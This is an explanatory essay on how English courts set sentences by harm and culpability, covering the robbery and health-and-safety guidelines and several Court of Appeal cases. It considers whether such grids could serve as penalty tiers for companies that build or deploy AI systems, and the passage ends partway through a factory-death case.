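# Sentencing by harm and culpability in England and Wales as a model for AI liability and penalty tiers

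## What do harm and culpability mean in English sentencing?

Criminal courts in England and Wales decide how severely to punish based on how much harm a crime did and how blameworthy the offender was. Lawyers call this blameworthiness culpability. The Sentencing Council, an official body, has written guidelines for most common offences, often with a grid of sentences that increase with harm or culpability. In most other countries judges sentence without formal guidelines, as the Sentencing Academy's *Sentencing Guidelines* (2025) explains.

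This method might help set penalties when an AI system causes serious harm. The penalty would rise with the severity of the harm and the blame of whoever was responsible, probably the companies that build or deploy AI systems. Nobody appears to have published a proposal to apply the English grid to AI, so the comparison analyses a possible scheme rather than an existing policy. It depends on what English law means by harm and culpability, and both terms are broader in law than in everyday use.

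### The test of seriousness

Under section 63 of the Sentencing Code, which makes up most of the *Sentencing Act 2020*, a court assessing the seriousness of an offence must consider the offender's culpability and any harm that the offence "caused", "was intended to cause" or "might foreseeably have caused". If a driver races through a crowded street and hits nobody, the injuries that the driving might foreseeably have caused still count towards the sentence. Almost the same words appeared in an Act of 2003, which the Sentencing Guidelines Council, the predecessor of today's Sentencing Council, quoted in its guideline on seriousness.

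Section 63 gives no weights for comparing, for example, a foreseeable injury with an actual one. The Sentencing Council supplies some of the missing detail in its General guideline, which courts use for offences that have no guideline of their own. The Council counts physical injury, psychological harm and financial loss as harm, along with their knock-on effects, and it accepts that the victim may be a community, the state or the environment. When the harm the offender intended differs from the harm that resulted, the court normally goes by the greater of the two.

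Risk gets a discount. The court considers both how likely the harm was and how bad it would have been, and then normally places the case one level below the same harm in fact. It may decline to do so where the likelihood or the extent was particularly high. The Council's table has four levels:

| Level | Actual harm | Risk placed at the same level |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | Very serious | None listed |
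| Second | Serious | High risk of very serious harm |
| Third | Significant | High risk of serious harm |
| Lowest | Low or none | High risk of significant harm |

The table exists because sentencers asked for it. In *General Guideline and Expanded Explanations* (2019), the Council describes interviews with 22 magistrates and district judges who tried out a draft. About half found it helpful. The others thought it dense and hard to navigate, and wanted more direction on sentence levels. The sample is small, but any general standard for AI penalties would probably draw the same complaint, because people who have to set an amount want more than a description of what to consider.

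Under the General guideline, courts assess culpability by considering the offender's role, any intention or premeditation, and the extent and sophistication of planning. The guideline also ranks culpability from deliberate conduct, the highest level, through recklessness (acting regardless of a foreseeable risk) and negligence (failing to take steps to guard against the harm), to low or no culpability.

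That scale is meant for offences that a person can commit without any particular state of mind, including strict liability offences, where the prosecution need not prove fault. Culpability at sentencing is therefore separate from the mental element that some crimes require for a conviction. A firm can be guilty of polluting a river even if nobody there wanted to pollute it, and the court then assesses blame when it sets the fine. Every convicted robber, by contrast, acted dishonestly and on purpose, so intention cannot distinguish one robber from another, and the Council bars courts from counting a factor already inherent in the offence. For such crimes, courts following the guideline consider planning and role instead.

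A developer will seldom intend the serious harm that its AI system causes. Most of the sorting would probably have to be between recklessness and negligence, so the definition of recklessness matters. In the 2004 guideline, a reckless offender was one who appreciated that at least some harm would result and went ahead anyway. The General guideline, which replaced it in October 2019, refers only to acting regardless of "the foreseeable risk". That could cover a company that never tried to find out what its model could do, but this reading is uncertain because English criminal law elsewhere generally requires that a reckless person was aware of the risk.

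### The Sentencing Council and the duty to follow its guidelines

The Sentencing Council, set up in April 2010, is an independent public body with 14 members that operates at arm's length from the Ministry of Justice. The Lady Chief Justice, who heads the judiciary, appoints the judicial members with the agreement of the Lord Chancellor, the government minister who is also Justice Secretary. The Lord Chancellor appoints the other members with the Lady Chief Justice's agreement. The Council includes judges from every level of court and people with experience of policing, prosecution, legal practice and the concerns of victims. Before issuing a guideline, it consults the public and estimates the effect on the prison population, and it later monitors the results. Its main aim is consistency. In the Sentencing Academy's example, an offence in Birmingham should not receive a lighter sentence than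 an identical one in Brighton.

The guidelines take their terms from Part 4 of the Coroners and Justice Act 2009. The *offence range* is the full span of sentences that the Council thinks may suit an offence. The Council divides cases into categories by culpability, harm and any other factor it considers particularly relevant, and gives each category a narrower *category range*. Each category also has a *starting point*, the sentence from which the court begins its calculation. The Council sets the starting point assuming that the offender pleaded not guilty, and before considering aggravating and mitigating factors, which move the sentence up or down once the court has chosen a category. For a street robbery of medium harm and culpability, for example, the starting point is four years in prison and the category range is three to six years.

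Section 59(1) of the Sentencing Code requires every court to follow any sentencing guideline relevant to the offender's case, unless the court is satisfied that doing so would be contrary to the interests of justice. The Sentencing Council's *Robbery Definitive Guideline* (2016) instead cites section 125(1) of the 2009 Act, which was in force when the guideline was printed. The Code replaced that provision in December 2020, keeping the same duty in the same words, and newer guidelines cite section 59(1).

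The duty leaves courts room for judgment. Under section 60, a court must decide which category most resembles the case and take its starting point from there. It must also keep the sentence within the offence range. But the section expressly creates no separate duty to stay within the category range, and the court need not choose a category if none sufficiently resembles the case. Reductions for a guilty plea or for helping the prosecution can take the sentence below even the offence range. Lord Judge, a former Lord Chief Justice, described these as guidelines, "not tramlines". An AI scheme modelled on the English one would also leave a good deal to judgment, so a company could not read its penalty off a table in advance.

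A guideline applies only after a court has convicted an offender of an offence. Of the 1,172,456 offenders whom adult criminal courts sentenced in 2018, about 85 per cent had committed a main offence with its own guideline in force, published or in preparation. The General guideline covered the rest, and it applies to organisations as well as adults. If Parliament created a new offence for AI developers, courts would presumably start with the General guideline too, and borrow what they could from the guidelines for similar offences.

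The *Sentencing Act 2026*, most of whose changes to the Council's work took effect on 22 March 2026, prevents the Council from issuing a definitive guideline without the consent of both the head of the judiciary and the Lord Chancellor, a government minister. The Lord Chancellor must also approve the Council's annual business plan, which lists the subjects for which it plans to prepare guidelines. A guideline for AI offences would therefore need the Lord Chancellor's approval twice, first as a subject in the business plan and then as a finished text.

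The change grew out of a dispute over guidelines the Council planned in 2025. The then Justice Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, believed they would lead to different treatment for different groups, and the government blocked them by legislation. Its September 2025 press release, *Justice Secretary introduces democratic lock over Sentencing Council*, defends the new power on the ground that Parliament, which answers to voters, should set policy, while judges keep control of individual sentences. In the House of Lords, Baroness Chakrabarti called the approval requirement "an encroachment on the independent judiciary", as Counsel's *The politicisation of sentencing guidance in England & Wales* reports, and suggested that the Justice Committee take the minister's place if the requirement had to stay. The Act is narrower than the press release implied. Either office-holder may refuse consent only where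 this is necessary to maintain public confidence in the criminal justice system, and must explain the refusal to Parliament. Still, public confidence can be interpreted broadly, and a minister could conceivably invoke it over penalties for a politically sensitive industry.

### Purposes and proportionality

Section 57 of the Code lists five purposes that a court must have regard to when sentencing an adult: punishment, the reduction of crime (including by deterrence), the reform and rehabilitation of offenders, protection of the public, and reparation to the people affected. The 2026 Act amended the fourth purpose so that protecting the public now expressly includes protecting "victims of crime". The Sentencing Council's *Amendments to sentencing guidelines following the Sentencing Act 2026* (2026) presents this as a clarification, and the Council has changed its General guideline to match.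 The same Act introduced a presumption that courts will suspend prison sentences of 12 months or less, so a short term in a guideline will now often mean no time in prison unless the offender breaches the suspended sentence order.

Section 57 does not rank the purposes of sentencing, and they can conflict. Deterrence might favour a very large fine for a small lapse if rivals were watching, while rehabilitation might favour leniency for a grave offence if the offender has already changed.

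Proportionality, the idea that punishment should match the seriousness of the offence, limits these pressures. The Code puts it into effect through specific rules, which override the duty to follow guidelines. A fine must reflect the seriousness of the offence, and a prison term must generally be the shortest that is commensurate with it. Since section 63 bases seriousness on culpability and harm, those two factors govern the size of the punishment as well as how courts rank cases.

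Matching punishment to seriousness requires both ranking cases and setting the overall level of penalties. A sentencing grid can ensure that a worse case receives more punishment than a milder one, but it cannot show that the overall level is right. If every figure in a guideline doubled, the ranking would stay the same, and we would need an outside argument about what offences deserve to judge whether the new figures were too high. Anyone designing penalty tiers for AI (bands of penalty for cases of different seriousness) would have to supply that argument separately.

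### What "liability" can mean

People who ask whether an AI company should be liable may be asking about private, public or criminal law, and the answer can differ in each. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, looks for problems in all three in its July 2025 discussion paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Law*.

Criminal punishment follows a conviction and expresses blame. A regulatory penalty is a sum that an authority, or sometimes a court, imposes for breaking the rules of a supervised activity, often without a criminal conviction. The Law Commission cites the European Union's AI Act as a prominent example of a regulatory framework, and the Act's penalties are of this kind. Punitive fines and regulatory penalties usually go to the state, while damages go to the person who suffered the loss and normally aim to compensate for it.

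The English sentencing method fits damages least easily. A driver who destroys an expensive car through slight carelessness normally owes its full value. Blame helps to decide whether the driver pays, but has little to do with how much. Sentencing and compensation do overlap, since reparation is among the purposes of sentencing and a criminal court can order an offender to compensate a victim. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement of July 2026, deals only with private-law claims over harm that nobody caused deliberately. Contracts will often settle who bears such losses. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* explains that a claimant without a contract must often rely on negligence, which means showing that the defendant owed a duty of care and broke it, and that harm resulted.

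Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) gives the example of a retailer that uses an AI system to forecast demand before Christmas. The system badly underestimates demand for a best-selling product, and the retailer loses millions in sales. The company that built the underlying model is the *developer*. The retailer is a *deployer*, because it put the system to use. If a third firm sold the retailer a forecasting application built on the model, that firm is also a deployer in the broad sense, because it offered the system to others. Some laws use the term "operator" instead of "deployer".

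As it stands, this is a dispute over money, and probably no one has committed an offence. If the retailer were a chain of pharmacies and the product were insulin, the same error, made with the same degree of care, could put patients in hospital. The harm would be greater, but culpability would be unchanged. If the developer had also seen the fault in testing and sold the model anyway, while the pharmacies had no way to discover it, the developer would be much more to blame than the pharmacies for the same injuries. A court using the English method would have to assess each company's culpability separately.

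## How does the robbery guideline turn a case into a sentence?

Robbery is theft with force or the threat of force, and the maximum sentence is life imprisonment. The offence covers both a man who shoves a stranger and takes their phone and a gang that raids a jeweller's after weeks of preparation. *Robbery* (2021), a paper for a Sentencing Council meeting, explains that the Council therefore divided the offence among three guidelines, all in force since April 2016. One covers street robbery and less sophisticated robbery of businesses, another covers professionally planned robbery of businesses, and the third covers robbery in a dwelling.

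The street guideline applies to robberies in public places, including taxis and public transport, and to unsophisticated robberies of shops and other businesses. Courts apply it in nine steps. The judge chooses a cell in the grid at step one and settles most of the sentence at step two.

### Choosing the category

At step one, the judge puts the case into one of three culpability categories and one of three harm categories, using only the factors the Sentencing Council lists.

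| Category | What puts a case there |
|---|---|
| Culpability A (high) | Using a weapon to inflict violence; producing a blade, firearm or imitation firearm to threaten violence; using very significant force; hostility based on religion, race, disability, sexual orientation or transgender identity |
| Culpability B (medium) | Producing any other weapon to threaten violence; threatening to use a weapon without producing it; cases between A and C |
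| Culpability C (lesser) | Taking part because of coercion, intimidation or exploitation; using or threatening minimal force; a mental or learning disability linked to the offence |
| Harm 1 | Serious physical or psychological harm to the victim; a serious effect on the business |
| Harm 2 | All cases between 1 and 3 |
| Harm 3 | Little or no physical or psychological harm; little or no effect on the business |

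The list of culpability factors is closed, so a judge cannot move a robber from category B to A for planning carefully or wearing a mask, which are considered at step two. In 2025 the Sentencing Council added a few words to its standard text for most guidelines to make this clear (*Miscellaneous amendments to sentencing guidelines*, 2025).

When a case has features of more than one category, the judge weighs them. Suppose a gang forces a frightened man to take part in a robbery, and he produces a knife. The knife points to category A and the coercion to category C. In the 2016 text, the catch-all part of category B covered only cases with no A or C characteristics, so read literally it excluded this man. The current online version, the Sentencing Council's *Robbery*, expressly puts a case in B if its A and C factors balance each other out.

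Producing a knife puts a robber in culpability category A, while producing a hammer puts him in B, even though a hammer can injure someone as badly. *Robbery* (2015), a paper for the Sentencing Council's October meeting that year, gives the reasons. Only 56 per cent of those who answered the consultation question agreed with treating blades and guns differently from other weapons, but the Council kept the distinction because of public concern about knife crime and earlier Court of Appeal rulings that sentences for knife offences must focus on reducing such offences. The culpability categories therefore reflect partly a policy of deterrence and partly a view about blame.

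Many respondents also objected to the distinction between producing a knife and claiming to have one, because the victim would probably be just as afraid. The Council replied that a robber who only claims to have a knife may not have one, and is less culpable than a robber who planned to bring one. The court still considers the victim's fear when it assesses harm.

The Council first drafted a harm category for injury "above the level of harm inherent in this offence". Asked whether the harm levels for street robbery were simple to interpret, 39 per cent of respondents said no, and most of them objected to that phrase. The Council then decided to describe only the most and least serious harm and to leave everything else in the middle. The extremes are now easier to recognise, but harm category 2 covers a very wide range of injuries. Courts consider harm that the robber caused or intended.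 The harm step does not mention harm that was only a foreseeable risk, although section 63 of the Sentencing Code does.

### The nine cells

The culpability and harm categories together determine which cell of the table below applies. Each cell gives the starting point, with the category range in brackets. The figures have not changed since 2016.

| | Culpability A | Culpability B | Culpability C |
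|---|---|---|---|
| **Harm 1** | 8 years (7–12) | 5 years (4–8) | 4 years (3–6) |
| **Harm 2** | 5 years (4–8) | 4 years (3–6) | 2 years (1–4) |
| **Harm 3** | 4 years (3–6) | 2 years (1–4) | 1 year (high level community order to 3 years) |

A community order is a sentence that the offender serves outside prison, for example by doing unpaid work. Under the 2026 presumption, courts will also often suspend a sentence at the one-year starting point.

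The starting point and range depend only on the total number of steps down from the top cell of the grid, so a step in harm counts as much as a step in culpability. One step down gives a starting point of five years, two steps give four years, three give two, and four give one. A coerced robber who causes serious injury therefore has the same starting point as a robber who threatens someone with a knife and does almost no harm. Section 63 sets no weights for harm and culpability, so someone designing penalties for AI companies could reasonably give harm more or less weight than culpability.

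The highest starting point is eight times the lowest, but the steps between them are uneven. Moving from culpability A to B reduces the starting point by three years when harm is serious, one year when it is in the middle category and two when it is minimal. These numbers don't follow a simple formula. The Council based the guidelines on an assessment of existing sentencing practice, then tested them against real Crown Court cases, aiming to keep sentence levels about the same. The designers of an AI grid would have no comparable body of past sentences to work from.

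The ranges also overlap heavily. A four-year sentence falls within the range for seven of the nine cells. This makes the choice of category less decisive, since two judges who disagree about it can still arrive at the same sentence. The Sentencing Council's *Robbery* (2015), a paper for its June meeting, proposed a range that would have allowed even more overlap, with two to seven years for high culpability and minimal harm, compared with three to six in the final guideline.

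### Adjusting the sentence

At step two the judge begins at the starting point and can first adjust for how serious the case is within its category. The 2016 text mentioned only increases, for cases of "particular gravity" with several features of high culpability or harm. After a judge complained that guidelines were unclear about such adjustments, the Sentencing Council wrote standard wording that allows them in either direction, for instance when a case falls close to the border between categories. The current online *Robbery* guideline includes this wording. The Council changed "adjustment of" the starting point to "adjustment from" it after the Criminal Bar Association, which represents criminal barristers, pointed out that a judge can depart from a starting point but cannot change it.

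The judge next considers aggravating and mitigating factors, including any the guideline doesn't list. Previous convictions and offending while on bail make the sentence longer by statute. Other aggravating factors include significant planning, a disguise, a vulnerable victim, valuable goods and a leading role in a group. Remorse, immaturity, serious illness and caring for dependent relatives can shorten the sentence. The online version adds mitigating factors to the 2016 text, including pregnancy, a deprived background and the prospect of work or training. If the factors are strong enough, the judge may go outside the category range.

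A court weighing so many facts can easily count one twice, and the Sentencing Council warns against this in notes attached to many of the factors. Under one of these notes, *A11 Others at risk*, danger to other people makes an offence more serious only if the court has not already counted it at step one. For the same reason, a judge who has put a robber in category A for producing a knife should not lengthen the sentence again because of the knife.

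Double counting can be harder to spot. When the Council consulted on its new standard wording, a committee of district judges noticed that a court might balance A and C factors to reach category B, then use the same mixture to adjust the sentence within B. The Council added a phrase to rule this out. Prosecutors may also charge possession of a weapon as a separate offence. Under the Council's guidance on sentencing for several offences, which By Lawyers' *Sentencing Guidelines Totality UK* reproduces, the robbery sentence should reflect the weapon, and it may be better for the two sentences to run at the same time.

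### The later steps

Steps three to nine mostly concern matters other than the seriousness of the robbery:

- **Step three:** the judge considers a reduction for helping the prosecution.
- **Step four:** the judge reduces the sentence for a guilty plea, by a third in the most generous case.
- **Step five:** the judge considers whether the offender is dangerous enough to need a life sentence or an extended one.
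- **Step six:** if there are several offences, the judge checks that the total sentence is proportionate.
- **Step seven:** the judge considers compensation and other orders. Under the online version, a court that decides against compensation for injury, loss or damage must give its reasons.
- **Step eight:** the judge gives reasons for the sentence and explains its effect.
- **Step nine:** the judge considers credit for time on bail under a tagged curfew.

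A grid for companies would need versions of several of these steps. For example, cooperation with investigators and early admissions are as useful from a company as from a robber.

### A robbery at an amusement arcade

The Court of Appeal's *Regina v Tyrone Conway* (2019) shows how the method works. At about 3.25am one day in November 2018, Conway stormed into a 24-hour amusement arcade where two women were working. He had a scarf and hood over his face and a hammer raised above his head. He demanded that one of the women open the office, grabbed her by her clothes and dragged her towards the door. Her colleague opened it, and Conway left with an estimated £200 to £300. His scarf had slipped, and one of the women had already recognised his voice because he used to be a customer.

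The trial judge used the street and less sophisticated commercial guideline. Producing a hammer to threaten someone put Conway in culpability B. The judge found that the women, being "made of stern stuff", had suffered no physical or psychological injury, although at least one had felt on edge since. He placed the case in harm category 2, possibly towards category 3. Culpability B and harm category 2 give a starting point of four years and a range of three to six.

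The aggravating factors were that Conway was under supervision after an earlier sentence, had previous convictions, had hidden his face and had planned the robbery. The judge also called the incident prolonged, because a few minutes would have felt much longer to the women. The mitigating factors were Conway's difficult upbringing, his lack of serious previous offences, and a period between 2006 and 2017 when he was off drugs and in work. The judge settled on five and a half years, with no reduction for a guilty plea because Conway had gone to trial.

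On appeal, Conway's barrister argued that the harm fell between categories 2 and 3. The Court of Appeal kept the case in category 2 because it could not say that Conway had intended only minimal harm. But it thought the judge had given too little weight to the robbery's lack of sophistication, the absence of lasting harm and Conway's record, which contained no robbery or serious violence. It reduced the sentence to four and a half years.

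The court therefore set the category by the harm intended, then lowered the sentence within that category because there was no lasting harm. That seems a sensible way to treat someone who threatens serious injury and causes none. The newer wording includes an adjustment for cases near a border, which would give the court a more explicit basis for this approach.

Small changes to the facts would have changed the sentence considerably. With a knife instead of a hammer, Conway would have been in category A, with a starting point of five years. If one of the women had also suffered serious psychological harm, the starting point would have been eight years. On the actual facts, a full reduction of a third for an early guilty plea would have cut the four and a half years to three.

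### Disputes over the category

In the Court of Appeal case *Regina v Callum John Connerty* (2019), the culpability category was in doubt. Connerty and two accomplices, all in disguise, robbed a convenience store in Bootle. One threatened the man behind the counter, and the robbers attacked a cash machine with a sledgehammer and a crowbar. Everyone agreed on harm category 2, and the prosecution proposed culpability B. The judge wondered whether the case belonged in A, which includes "very significant force", although the robbers had used that force on a machine rather than a person.

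The judge seems to have favoured category A but did not decide the point. He took category B, found six aggravating factors and went above the range, to seven and a half years. Full credit for pleading guilty reduced this to five years. Connerty's barrister objected that the judge had used the aggravating factors to lift the case into the higher category's range, and then again to push the sentence almost to the top of that range.

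The Court of Appeal agreed. It set the sentence at six years, the top of the range for category B, and then took off a third for the guilty plea, leaving four years. Six years is also within the range for category A and above its starting point. Because the ranges overlap, the court could avoid deciding whether force against property counts, which it would probably have had to decide otherwise.

Courts can also go wrong after choosing the right category. In the Court of Appeal's *Regina v Lee Pritchard, Brad Arnold, Aiden Jenkins* (2018), masked robbers armed with an ice pick, a spirit level and a wooden stick took about £2,000 from a shop and its assistant. The ice pick put culpability in category A and harm was in category 2, so the starting point was five years. The trial judge raised this to a "base line" of eight years for the factors all the men shared, then adjusted each man's sentence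 separately.

The Court of Appeal saw a danger that sentences would grow "by instalments" to a length that would otherwise be hard to justify. It wanted a single balancing exercise for each man.

| Offender | Trial judge, before any plea reduction | Court of Appeal, before any plea reduction | Main reason for the difference between the men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pritchard | 10 years | 8 years | Recent violent offences |
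| Arnold | 9 years | 7 years | Earlier robbery, but still young |
| Jenkins | 7 years | 5 years | Young, with no previous convictions |

Arnold's guilty plea reduced his sentence by 25 per cent, from seven years to five years and three months. All three men's sentences started from the same cell in the guideline's table, but before any plea reduction the longest was 60 per cent longer than the shortest.

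### Why one offence has three grids

The previous guideline gave no detailed guidance on robbery in homes or professionally planned robbery of businesses, as the Sentencing Council noted when it announced the new guidelines. The Council first planned separate guidelines for street, commercial and dwelling robbery, but in testing some people could not tell whether robbing a taxi driver was a street robbery or a commercial one. The Council also worried that putting corner shops in the same grid as sophisticated raids would increase sentences for the shop robberies. The Association of British Convenience Stores had the opposite concern, that a small shop's losses would always look minor beside a jeweller's, even if they seriously damaged the business.

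Grouping the less sophisticated commercial robberies with street robbery dealt with both problems. It also let the Council treat the value of the goods differently in street and professional robberies. A street robber may not know what is in a bag, so value is often a matter of chance and counts only at step two. Professional robbers usually choose a business because they expect valuable goods there, so under their guideline very high value puts a case in harm category 1. In a dwelling, harm category 1 also includes very high value, as well as ransacking, vandalising or soiling the home.

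All three grids follow the same pattern, with sentences that depend only on the number of steps below the top cell:

| Steps below the top cell | Street and less sophisticated | Professionally planned | Dwelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 years (7–12) | 16 years (12–20) | 13 years (10–16) |
| One | 5 years (4–8) | 9 years (7–14) | 8 years (6–10) |
| Two | 4 years (3–6) | 5 years (4–8) | 5 years (4–8) |
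| Three | 2 years (1–4) | 3 years (2–5) | 3 years (2–5) |
| Four | 1 year (high level community order to 3 years) | 2 years (18 months to 4 years) | 18 months (1–3 years) |

The choice of guideline matters most for the worst cases, because the professional guideline doubles the street guideline's starting point in the top cell but adds only a year in the middle one. The border between the two is rather vague. The professional guideline covers robberies with "a significant degree of planning, sophistication or organisation". The judge in Connerty's case found a significant amount of planning, yet everyone accepted that the street guideline applied and treated the planning as an aggravating factor. If AI penalties came in several grids, companies would have good reason to argue about which grid applied before they argued about culpability.

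### The robber's role

In planned robbery and dwelling robbery, an offender's role in a group helps to decide the culpability category. A leading role points to category A, a significant role to B, and a limited function under someone else's direction to C. For a planned robbery in harm category 2, the starting points for A, B and C are nine, five and three years. Role is one factor among several, so a junior member who stabbed a guard would have features of both A and C, and the judge would have to weigh them.

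Under the street guideline, a leading role counts only at step two, as an aggravating factor. Four respondents to the consultation wanted group activity to count at step one for street robbery as well. The Council refused, because two friends who committed an unplanned mugging might then count as a gang and receive much longer sentences. The Criminal Bar Association had suggested that robbing as part of a group should aggravate the offence whatever the offender's role, but the Council kept the factor limited to leaders.

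The role factors account for offenders who contribute in very different ways to the same harm. An organiser who stays at home and never touches a weapon can be in category A, while the driver who follows instructions is in category C. The developer and deployer of an AI system might also contribute differently to the same harm, though controlling a system is not quite the same as leading a gang.

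## What changes when the offender is a company and the harm is a risk?

A company cannot go to prison, so English courts usually fine it, and a fine that could ruin a small business could make no difference to a huge one. Many corporate offences also consist of creating a danger, whether or not anybody gets hurt. The robbery guideline deals with neither problem. The closest English precedent for fining a firm over a dangerous system is probably *Health and Safety Offences, Corporate Manslaughter and Food Safety and Hygiene Offences* (2015), which the Sentencing Council wrote and courts have followed since 1 February 2016.

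The main offences come from the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. Employers must protect their staff, and anyone else their business puts at risk, so far as is reasonably practicable. There is no maximum fine, and the guideline's figures for organisations run from £50 to £10 million. As with robbery, the court follows nine steps and begins by choosing categories of culpability and harm.

### Culpability as distance from a standard

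Courts assess a robber's culpability mainly by weapons, force and coercion, but they assess an organisation's by how far it fell below the standard it should have met.

| Culpability | Test | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | Broke the law deliberately or flagrantly disregarded it | None listed |
| High | Fell far short of the standard, or had serious or systemic failures in dealing with risks | Did not adopt measures that the industry recognises as standard; ignored concerns from employees or others; changed nothing after earlier incidents; let the breach continue for a long time |
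| Medium | Fell short by an amount between high and low | Had safety systems but did not follow or apply them well enough |
| Low | Did not fall far short | Made significant efforts that proved inadequate; had no warning of the risk; had only minor failings in an isolated incident |

Only the top level of culpability requires anything like intention. To find high culpability, a court can rely on incident logs, staff complaints and industry standards without establishing what any particular manager thought. Under the Council's separate guideline for individuals who commit the same offences, high culpability means the person foresaw the risk, or was wilfully blind to it, and took it anyway. The test for organisations is easier to apply to a large firm, where many people may each know part of the problem. It works best in industries with settled standards. In a newer industry such as AI, prosecutors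 would probably rely more on ignored warnings and earlier incidents.

The level of culpability can be hard to settle even in an old industry, as in the Court of Appeal's *Regina v Nestle UK* (2021). In 2016 a conveyor belt at Nestlé's factory in Halifax dragged a worker's arm into unguarded rollers and broke it. The prosecution argued for high culpability because guarding dangerous machinery is a recognised industry standard. Nestlé argued for low culpability because it had made significant efforts and had no warning. The judge chose medium. Nestlé had obtained risk assessments of the machine in 2009 and 2013, but outsiders had carried them out without help from the people who operated it. The Court of Appeal agreed with the judge.

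### Harm as a risk

The court reads the harm category from a table, based on how serious the harm could have been and how likely it was. The prosecution does not have to prove that the breach hurt anyone.

| Likelihood of harm | Level A: death, lifelong dependence on care, or a much shorter life | Level B: a permanent condition, or a substantial long-term effect on daily life or work | Level C: anything less |
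|---|---|---|---|
| High | Category 1 | Category 2 | Category 3 |
| Medium | Category 2 | Category 3 | Category 4 |
| Low | Category 3 | Category 4 | Category 4, towards the bottom of the range |

A low chance of killing someone therefore ranks the same as a high chance of a minor injury. The Council attached no percentages to "high", "medium" and "low". Level A is also the same for one death as for a thousand, so a small chance of a catastrophe is hard to place in the table.

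The court then considers whether the breach exposed a number of workers or members of the public to the risk, and whether it was a significant (more than trivial) cause of actual harm. If either applies, the court must consider moving up a category or substantially up within the range. It should not move up a category if the actual harm was less serious than the harm risked.

Under the General guideline, a risk of harm normally ranks one level below the same harm when it actually occurs. Here the court starts from the risk and adds to the penalty if the harm happened. In Nestlé's case the judge raised the figure from £300,000 to £500,000 because other workers had faced the same danger and the missing guard had caused the injury. Nestlé objected that the man might have been cleaning the roller rather than watching it. The Court of Appeal held this made no difference, since employers should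 expect workers to be careless at times.

Exposing a dozen factory workers to a risk can justify moving up a harm category, and the guideline has no further step for exposing a million people. That simplification is reasonable for factories and building sites, but it would be a serious gap for software with millions of users.

### Fines that depend on turnover

At step two the court uses the organisation's annual turnover to choose one of four fine tables. A micro organisation has a turnover of up to £2 million, a small one £2 million to £10 million, a medium one £10 million to £50 million, and a large one £50 million or more. These are the starting points for large organisations, with the ranges in brackets:

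| Culpability | Harm 1 | Harm 2 | Harm 3 | Harm 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Very high** | £4m (£2.6m–£10m) | £2m (£1m–£5.25m) | £1m (£500,000–£2.7m) | £500,000 (£240,000–£1.3m) |
| **High** | £2.4m (£1.5m–£6m) | £1.1m (£550,000–£2.9m) | £540,000 (£250,000–£1.45m) | £240,000 (£120,000–£700,000) |
| **Medium** | £1.3m (£800,000–£3.25m) | £600,000 (£300,000–£1.5m) | £300,000 (£130,000–£750,000) | £130,000 (£50,000–£350,000) |
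| **Low** | £300,000 (£180,000–£700,000) | £100,000 (£35,000–£250,000) | £35,000 (£10,000–£140,000) | £10,000 (£3,000–£60,000) |

The highest starting point is 400 times the lowest, compared with eight times for street robbery. The comparison is rough because it sets fines against years in prison. Part of the difference arises because every robbery involves deliberate force or threats, while a health and safety breach can be anything from an isolated slip to deliberately risking people's lives.

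The starting point falls most sharply, proportionally, between medium and low culpability, where it is divided by at least four, and by 13 in harm category 4. Each other step down in culpability or harm roughly halves it, except that at low culpability each step down in harm cuts it to about a third. On Nestlé's facts, the starting point for a large company would have been £540,000 at high culpability, £300,000 at medium and £35,000 at low.

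Unlike the robbery ranges, the ranges for medium and low culpability hardly overlap in that harm category. Two judges who disagree about the level will therefore usually set very different fines, which gives companies good reason to contest it.

Starting points also jump from one turnover band to the next. In the most serious cell, they are £250,000 for a micro organisation, £450,000 for a small one, £1.6 million for a medium one and £4 million for a large one. A firm whose turnover grows from £49 million to £50 million faces a starting point two and a half times as high. The Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator for workplace safety, asked whether courts could adjust the starting point for a firm's position within its band. The Sentencing Council replied in 2025 that another formal adjustment would overcomplicate the guidelines, and that courts could address the issue when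 they reviewed the fine later.

After finding the starting point, the court considers aggravating and mitigating factors. Cutting costs at the expense of safety, falsifying documents and obstructing justice all raise the fine, and relevant recent convictions are likely to raise it substantially. A good safety record, voluntary repairs, self-reporting and unusually full cooperation lower it.

### Stepping back

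Turnover is a crude measure of what a company can afford. A wholesaler may make a penny of profit on each pound of sales, while a software firm makes thirty pence. At steps three and four, the court must therefore "step back" from the proposed fine and check it against the company's overall finances and the purposes of sentencing. It can set a fine above or below the range.

At step three the court looks at profit, and may lower the fine for a company with a small profit margin or raise it for one with a large margin. It normally adds any measurable saving from the breach. If a firm saved £300,000 by skipping safety tests and the fine so far is £500,000, the court would normally raise it to £800,000. The principle is that breaking the law should never cost a company less than proper precautions would have. The fine must also have enough economic impact to make managers and shareholders take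 the law seriously. In some bad cases, it may be acceptable for the fine to put the company out of business.

At step four, the court considers whether the fine would harm employees, customers, the local economy or the company's ability to compensate victims and improve safety. It does not count the effect on shareholders or directors. A public or charitable body should normally get a substantial reduction if it can show that the fine would significantly affect its services.

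The court expects the company to provide three years of accounts. If it doesn't, the court may infer that it can pay any fine. The court normally considers only the company's own finances, although many companies belong to much richer groups. *Sentencing very large organisations* (Green and Mallon, 2021) describes the case of NPS London, which had a turnover of about £6 million, while its parent organisations had more than £125 million. The trial judge treated it as large. The Court of Appeal held that a court must choose the table of fines by the offender's own turnover, because a company is legally separate from its owners. But the parent had promised financial support, so the court refused to lower the fine because of the company's losses.

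The Court of Appeal ruled similarly in October 2019 in a case against a company in the Bupa group. The trial judge had doubled the company's fine because its parent was wealthier, and the court overturned the increase (CMS Law-Now, *Sentence the operating company not the parent*, 2019). A court sentencing a small AI developer with a wealthy parent would therefore start with the table for small firms, although it might still consider the parent's money at the review.

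The remaining steps resemble those for robbery, including a reduction of up to a third for a guilty plea. The court can also order the company to fix the danger. It usually leaves compensation for death or serious injury to the civil courts, since insurance normally covers it.

### A death at a Whirlpool factory

The Court of Appeal's judgment in *Whirlpool UK Appliances Ltd v R* (2017) contains a full calculation of a fine. In March 2015 Clive Dalley, a self-employed contractor, was working on fire detectors from a raised platform at a factory near Bristol. A maintenance worker elsewhere in the factory started an overhead conveyor, and one of its hanging baskets knocked the platform over. Dalley died ten days later. Whirlpool had not required him to prepare a risk assessment for that job, and it could have used its work permit to identify the danger of using a platform near the conveyor.

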